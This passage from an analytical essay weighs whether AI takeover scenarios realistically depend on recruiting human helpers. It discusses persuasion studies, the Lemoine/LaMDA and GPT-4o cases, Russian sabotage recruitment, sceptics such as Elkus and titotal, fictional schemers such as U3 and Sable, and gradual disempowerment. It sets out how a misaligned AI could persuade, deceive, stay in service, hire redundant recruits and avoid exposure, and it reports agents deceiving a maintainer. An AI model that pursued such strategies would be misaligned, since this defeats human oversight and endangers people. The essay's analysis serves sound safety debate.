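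The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and could win prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. These debaters improved slightly, possibly by chance, and the AI systems still outperformed them by 4.1 points.

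The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters needed about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. So an AI that pretended to be a person in a live chat would have to give up most of this advantage or risk being detected. By e-mail it could write as much as it liked, because the recipient can't see how long a message took to write.

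Another result suggests that telling a false story may not hinder a recruiter much. Participants were barely more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of its claims were inaccurate, and false claims persuaded them about as well as true ones.

In the final experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The AI competed with 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence over a neutral chat, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence. The difference in skill was large, but the stake was very small. The participants had also agreed to take part in a paid study, and few people think it wrong to give to Save the Children. A landlord wondering about an odd tenant would have more to lose and could stop reading the AI's messages.

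The effects also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. This fading hardly matters if an AI needs somebody to open a door once, but an AI that needs an employee to stay silent for a year would have to keep persuading her. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect.

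Outside experiments, people who talk to chatbots for months have sometimes acted on the chatbots' behalf. In an early case, Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, was testing the company's chatbot LaMDA for discriminatory language when he came to believe that it was a person. He has said that LaMDA asked him for a lawyer and that he invited one to his home to talk to it. In June 2022 he made his views public and published a conversation with the system. Google disputed his claims and dismissed him the following month.

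Lemoine resembles the employee whom Dassanayake and colleagues worry about, who decides that an AI deserves moral consideration and that her company is treating it wrongly. He knew he was dealing with an AI, and he went against his employer over it and suffered for it. Google had assigned him to talk to LaMDA, which nobody had designed to win him over. But he told journalists, which would hinder an AI trying to act in secret, and he didn't copy the model or help it escape.

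Larger groups have campaigned for a chatbot too. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a friend or a partner. They knew GPT-4o was an AI, and as far as anyone knows, they decided on their own to try to save it. Their protests got OpenAI to bring it back for paying customers within days, and it stayed available until early 2026. Such users would be useful to an AI that wanted to stay in service, and it wouldn't have to reveal a plan to them or even have one.

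Adele Lopez describes stranger behaviour in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), an essay based mainly on public posts by users of GPT-4o. In long conversations, the chatbot had taken on a persona that talked about spirals and awakening. Some users then published its manifestos, argued for AI rights on its behalf and spread text meant to bring out the same persona in other people's chatbots. These users are the closest to converts in the record so far, because they knew they were serving an AI and believed in it. Lopez's comparison with parasites doesn't require the personas to have a plan, because a parasite can spread without one. Her examples come from people who chose to post, so they can't show how common this is. Posting text online is legal and easy, and the users who did it may have had plenty of time and few other people to talk to.

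### Strangers hired for sabotage

Anonymous recruiters have persuaded strangers to commit serious crimes, although these recruiters were human. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European authorities have blamed Russian intelligence for a series of fires and other attacks by people whom handlers recruited through messaging apps, mainly Telegram. Most of the recruits know they are breaking the law, but many don't know who they are working for.

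The pay is modest for the risk. According to Lithuanian prosecutors, handlers promised two Ukrainian teenagers €10,000 for arson attacks, including one at an IKEA shop in Vilnius in 2024, and one of them received a used BMW. In Poland, members of one network started with small jobs such as putting up leaflets and went on to install cameras beside railway lines that carried aid to Ukraine. Schelling's advice to split a large bargain into small ones evidently works for a spy service. In December 2023, a court in Lublin convicted 14 of the recruits and sentenced them to between 13 months and six years.

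A British case shows that both sides can be unreliable. In March 2024, men hired by Dylan Earl, who was in contact with Russia's Wagner mercenary group on Telegram, set fire to a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine, and one of them filmed it. Earl's contact complained that Earl had acted too early and without approval, and objected to paying him. Earl later received a 17-year prison sentence. The court also convicted an acquaintance who had learned about Earl's plans and told nobody.

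These cases make it harder to argue that nobody would do something dangerous for an anonymous client who might not pay. They can't show how many people a handler has to approach for each one who agrees, because the police and the press mostly hear about attacks that happened and recruits who got caught. Hagen raised the same problem with Grimes's failed secrets.

A state can also survive losses that an AI might not. When Polish police arrest a man with a camera, his handler remains in Russia and can hire somebody else the next day. Everyone already suspects Russia, so each arrest reveals little, and it hardly matters to Russia if one recruit in a hundred informs. If a misaligned AI depended on nobody knowing about it, each of those arrests could end its plan. An AI that had already escaped and that the authorities were hunting would be in a position more like the handler's.

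No known case shows whether anyone would knowingly take a serious risk to help an AI gain power. The saboteurs took serious risks, but for people, and the workers on RentAHuman took only trivial risks for clients who may have been AIs. Lemoine comes closest, since he knew LaMDA was an AI and lost his job over it, but its only request to him was for a lawyer. Researchers would struggle to find out by experiment, because volunteers who knew about the experiment would also know that no takeover would follow, and it would be unethical to run it on people who didn't know.

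## What do sceptics say the stories skip, and what do defenders answer?

Nobody knows how people would respond to an AI's bid for power, so anyone who writes a takeover scenario has to assume something about them. Sceptics complain that these writers make people far too easy to use. Adam Elkus argues this in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023). He borrows the word "friction" from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who used it for everything that goes wrong when a plan is carried out. In stories of AI doom, Elkus says, only the humans suffer from friction. The AI depends entirely on people to act for it, yet it never has serious trouble getting them to do what it wants.

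### Unreliable people

Elkus's main example is Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Putin planned it with a small circle and relied on his secret services to tell him which Ukrainians would collaborate and which would fight. Informants told the spies what they wanted to hear, the spies did the same for their superiors, and Putin found out too late how wrong the reports were. An AI that worked through intermediaries would also depend on reports from people with reasons to lie.

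People already cheat machines routinely. The New Atlantis mentions Uber and Lyft drivers who colluded to make the companies' software raise fares, and the trade in fake website clicks. Elkus suggests that a better doom story would be a black comedy in which a scheming AI simulates its own takeover, finds that hucksters swindle it and elderly residents block its building plans, and decides to try running a social media company first.

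He doesn't discuss recruits who blunder, boast, quit or inform, but his argument easily extends to them. The man who photographs a back entrance for an AI agent could send the same picture five times, photograph the wrong building, or tell his friends about his strange client.

An AI can reduce some of this risk by hiring more people than it needs. If each recruit has a 30% chance of failing to do the job, and three recruits work separately, the chance that all three fail is less than 3%. Extra recruits make up for those who cheat or blunder, but each extra recruit is also another person who could inform on the AI.

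Elkus asks how an AI could manipulate its way to world power when the whole American public health community couldn't get people to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. But health officials needed most of the public to comply, while an AI looking for a courier needs only one person and can ignore everyone who refuses. The comparison works better as an argument about secrecy, because the AI does need almost everyone it approaches to keep quiet.

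Elkus concedes that none of this decisively refutes the scenarios. Human organisations often get results from terrible recruits. Dylan Earl's Wagner contact complained that Earl had acted too early, but the London warehouse still burned.

A defender can also reply that most reports about an AI's recruiting would look like reports of ordinary fraud. Suppose the police in some country hear about 100,000 odd job offers and suspicious clients a year, and an AI is behind 200 of them. A file picked at random would have a 1 in 500 chance of involving the AI, and even then it might not mention one. The recruiting becomes easier to detect as the approaches add up. Most of the saboteurs in Europe knew very little about their clients, but the authorities still noticed a pattern in the attacks and blamed Russian intelligence.

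### More people, more steps

Each recruit also adds a step that has to succeed, which makes the plan less likely to work, as with any detailed plot. If six people must each do one job, and each job has a 70% chance of success, the whole plan has about a 12% chance of working.

But this calculation assumes the AI gets only one try at each job. If it could turn to a second person whenever the first one failed, the plan's chance of success would rise to 57%, and with a third person, to 85%. An AI with many copies could also run several plans at once. In a contest for the leadership of a political party, for example, it could secretly advise every candidate, so its plan wouldn't depend on who won.

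The number of steps therefore matters much less than what happens when one fails. Suppose each attempt has a 70% chance of success, a 20% chance of failing undetected and a 10% chance of failing in a way that exposes the AI. Even if the AI can keep trying until it is exposed, it gets each job done only 87.5% of the time (0.7/0.8), and all six about 45% of the time. With twenty jobs, the chance of finishing them all falls to 7%. A sceptic who counts steps needs to show that some failures would expose the AI, a claim a defender can answer only by showing that nearly all failures would go undetected.

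In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, the blogger titotal (2024) expects that if many AIs are plotting takeovers, the one that most overrates its chances will act first, probably fail, and alert people to the others. The title refers to a video-game player who charges at the monsters before his team is ready and gets everybody killed.

In titotal's simplest model, 1,000 scheming AIs each estimate how many years of preparation would give them, say, an 80% chance of winning. The estimates average 10 years, which is the right answer, with a standard deviation of 2. Most of the AIs are therefore roughly right, but the first attack most often comes after about 3.8 years. In a second model, developers release the AIs over five years, and the later ones need less preparation and estimate it more accurately. The median first attack then comes after 1.7 years and is 7.6 years premature.

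The result holds with far fewer than a thousand schemers. In the simple model, each AI is as likely to guess too low as too high, so with ten AIs the chance that none moves too early is about one in a thousand (0.5¹⁰). With three AIs, it is one in eight.

titotal describes these as toy models, and they cover when the first attack comes but not whether it fails. An AI that struck eight years into a ten-year plan might still win. The models also assume that the AIs' mistakes are independent, but a thousand copies of one AI would probably make much the same mistake.

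In the story titotal uses to illustrate the idea, early chatbots try to recruit people to "let them out", but they are so bad at it that nobody takes them seriously. Years later, an AI that is supposed to be building a car factory kills several people to hide a secret laboratory in the basement. Dozens of AIs that had seemed loyal then reveal themselves at the same time because they expect a crackdown. After a further attack kills thousands, the major powers ban nearly all AI development.

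titotal admits that laughable early attempts could make people less careful, and that the argument fails if an AI goes from harmless to unstoppable very quickly. It has a more modest consequence for human helpers, which titotal doesn't draw. Every clumsy approach that becomes public gives a bank or a landlord a reason to look harder at the next odd client. A cautious AI could spend a year vetting each recruit to avoid being the clumsy one, but during that year its developers might replace it, or a rival AI might act first.

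### What thinking harder cannot supply

Elkus believes that other people's minds will always be partly unpredictable, however clever the person trying to predict them. There is good reason to think this applies to an AI too, because persuading a particular person depends on facts about that person, and an AI can't get a missing fact by thinking harder about the facts it has. After a week of chatting with a guard, it might have worked out his age, his education and how he votes, but it wouldn't know that his sister had rung him that morning to say a charming caller had emptied her savings account.

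Some defenders, including Carl Shulman, accept a limit of this kind, and so does *AI 2027*. AI systems argued better than the best humans in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, so sceptics can no longer claim that they don't. But the people in those experiments had far less at stake than a recruit would.

An AI can also collect the missing facts, as Sable does by putting a version of itself on almost everybody's phone or computer. Or it can give up on the guard and write to ten thousand people whose sisters haven't rung them, though this brings back the risk that one of them will report it.

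Institutions add a further limit because they often require more than one person to approve an action. A bank may require two signatures on a large transfer. If an AI could persuade one employee in ten, and the two signers decided independently, it would persuade both only once in a hundred attempts.

The best reply to the point about institutions is that their checks may fail when people rely on the AI for information. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the members of the oversight committee can compare notes, but Agent-5 supplies most of what they compare. Requiring a second signature does little to protect a bank if both employees ask the same assistant whether to sign. Institutions can also lead people to obey orders they would never take from a stranger. In Clymer's story, a naval officer checks his order as required, finds that the codes match, and fires.

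The New Atlantis adds that people facing such an AI would have deceptive and manipulative machines of their own. They would presumably also use some of them to spot deception. That helps only if those machines are loyal to their users, and Karnofsky's 2036 scenario simply assumes that they aren't.

Defenders reply most effectively when they accept that persuasion has limits and point out how little of it the AI needs. Those limits would help Bostrom's guards resist the AI and would make converts less likely, but they wouldn't stop a front company from having the clerk rent a warehouse, because nobody has to change her mind to get her to do it. Anyone arguing that her part of the plan would fail has to discuss company registers, bank checks and what she might notice at work.

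### Superintelligence in the gaps

An author can avoid all these objections by replying that the AI is cleverer than the person objecting. Clymer was tempted to do this because the ending seemed obvious to him once U3 had escaped onto the internet. At that point, he thought, U3 was like a chess grandmaster who was already a queen up. But he rejected this "superintelligence of the gaps" and wrote out the steps.

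The chess comparison is a reasonable argument for leaving out the steps, since anyone can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner, though hardly anyone can predict the moves. It fits human recruits less well because, unlike chess pieces, they can stay at home, sell what they know or go to the police. There is also no track record to show how well a superintelligence would manage people who can do these things.

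In Clymer's story, U3 has this kind of trouble with governments. It starts the war between the United States and China in the hope that it will turn nuclear, but national security officials are suspicious about how the war began, and a nuclear exchange looks increasingly unlikely. Clymer remarks that even a superintelligence can't dictate the course of history. Yet he doesn't let the laboratory workers become suspicious and spoil part of a plan as the officials do, even though the workers have a dead animal in front of them.

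The Sable story also has a gap near the beginning, where Sable becomes a schemer during a single overnight run. The cause is a new technique that makes it smarter the more chips it uses and that its maker doesn't fully understand. The speed helps the plot, because nobody gets the months or years in which they might have become suspicious. A reader can also doubt any of the events that follow, which include the theft of the model, the stolen cryptocurrency, the people who have fallen in love with a chatbot, and the disease.

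The Sable story may not need so many human helpers. For years, Yudkowsky had to answer people who said that nobody would be foolish enough to connect a dangerous AI to the internet or let it near a factory, and the story still includes elaborate steps to get Sable that kind of access. Companies now routinely give AI systems internet access. In *AI 2027*, the AIs get into the factories much more easily because the factories' owners want them there.

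Clymer, like Yudkowsky and Soares, answers that his story is only one example. He calls it "a sampling from the futures" that frighten him most, and they present Sable's route as an illustration. If there were 200 independent routes to a takeover, each with a 0.1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be about 18%. A critic who shows that one of them can't work would lower that chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

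That defence fails if the routes share a step. If all 200 need a stranger to do an illegal job and keep quiet about it, evidence that strangers rarely do so makes all 200 less likely. Recruitment deserves attention because an AI without robots needs people to do physical work on nearly every route. But the shared step may be much easier, such as getting an employee to sign for a parcel.

### The channel nobody has thought of

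Yudkowsky and Soares give the defenders' most sweeping answer on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. Even if governments secured the internet and every laboratory that makes DNA, they write, a superintelligence "would just find some other channel that wasn’t locked down". It might start a cult or a religion, or buy robots and have them build a secret laboratory. They think it would most likely use a channel that people can't anticipate today. They reason that any channel a superintelligence can use to do good is one it can also use to do harm.

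The channels defenders name don't avoid the problem of human helpers. A cult needs converts, who have to believe far more than the clerk does and tend to tell their families about it. Robots have to come from a seller and go to an address, and at present somebody has to repair them. Defenders also suggest a channel nobody can anticipate, but it is hard to think of any evidence that would count against that suggestion.

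Blocking one way of recruiting people can't refute the claim that a superintelligence would find human helpers, because there might always be another way. A failed attempt can't refute it either. If an AI founded a religion and nobody joined, a defender could say that the AI wasn't a superintelligence, or that the religion was a distraction. A superintelligence that tried everything and failed would be real evidence against the claim, but Yudkowsky and Soares would say that nobody should run that experiment, which follows if they are right about the danger.

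An untestable claim can still be true. A locksmith who says he can open any door doesn't have to name the tool in advance, but he can be asked to open twenty doors. Researchers could run a similar test on AI systems that are not yet dangerous. They could give models of increasing ability the same task in a sealed mock-up of an office, block the obvious route, and count how often each model finds another that relies on a person. If the more capable models succeeded much more often, even as the defences improved, Yudkowsky and Soares would have some support. If the success rate stayed flat over several generations of models, they would have to explain why a superintelligence would break the pattern.

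The UK AI Security Institute's incident of July 2026 was an accidental test of roughly this kind. The agents looked for other channels even in some runs where the intended route was open. They didn't always find one that worked, since the maintainer they tried to deceive rejected the code.

Anyone who relies on the unknown channel to dismiss a failed recruitment as evidence against the danger can't count a believable one as evidence for it, so the Sable story is then no evidence of how likely a takeover is. The answer also doesn't help scenarios with weaker AIs, such as Karnofsky's, where the AIs are about as capable as people. A bank that checked its customers properly might well stop a few of those AIs.

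Yudkowsky and Soares wouldn't be much troubled by this. They conclude that a rogue superintelligence has to be stopped before anyone builds it, and that conclusion doesn't depend on which channel the AI uses. They think hardening the world against even the foreseeable attacks would be the most difficult thing humanity has ever done, and that it almost surely wouldn't work.

### Handing over power without being recruited

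Critics on the other side think the stories make losing control look too difficult. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could lose its influence permanently "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI systems. People hand over one task after another because an AI does it better or more cheaply, until they can no longer take the tasks back. No AI has to bribe, fool or convert anyone for this to happen.

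Kulveit and colleagues start from why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national output has gone to labour for over a century. Businesses need people as workers and customers, so they have to offer them something. Governments need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff their offices. Votes and strikes matter too, but Kulveit and colleagues think this less visible dependence may do even more to keep institutions on the side of the public.

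AI could end the dependence of companies and governments on people. A company that keeps its staff, or makes them check everything the AI does, loses business to one that doesn't. Young people stop training for work they expect an AI to take over, which leaves fewer people able to do it. A government funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want. The citizens could still vote to protect human jobs, but the companies would have more money than ever to spend on changing the law and public opinion.

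None of the sceptics' objections about recruits applies to this account. The clerk's honest employer replaces her with software because its competitors have done the same, so she doesn't have to trust a promise, keep a secret or work for a front company. The software wouldn't even have to be very good, as long as the managers believed it was.

The account also weakens those objections when they are aimed at ordinary takeover stories. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security apparatus. Those people can refuse an order, leak it or carry it out badly, and people like them cause much of the friction Elkus describes. The paper doesn't apply this to an AI that is secretly looking for helpers, but such an AI would face fewer of these obstacles as jobs were automated. Employers might like to automate the jobs of the compliance officer who asks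 who really owns the logistics firm and the guard who won't open the door, so a misaligned AI that waited ten years might not have to get past either of them.

It is debatable whether this would be a takeover at all, since people would have agreed to each step and might be comfortable throughout. In the milder version, they stay rich but lose their say in what the economy is for. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and eventually food. The argument also depends on AI becoming the better choice in almost every role, and on voters losing for years to companies they outnumber. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the economy, culture and the state would all be shifting at once, so people couldn't rely on any of them to correct the others.

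Some of this can be checked along the way, unlike the channel that nobody has thought of. If AI is replacing people in the way the paper describes, the share of income that goes to labour should eventually fall well below its long-standing 60%. Wages are a less reliable guide because, in the paper's simple illustrative model, they rise at first and collapse only shortly before AI can do everything. A decade of good pay therefore wouldn't show that the paper is wrong.
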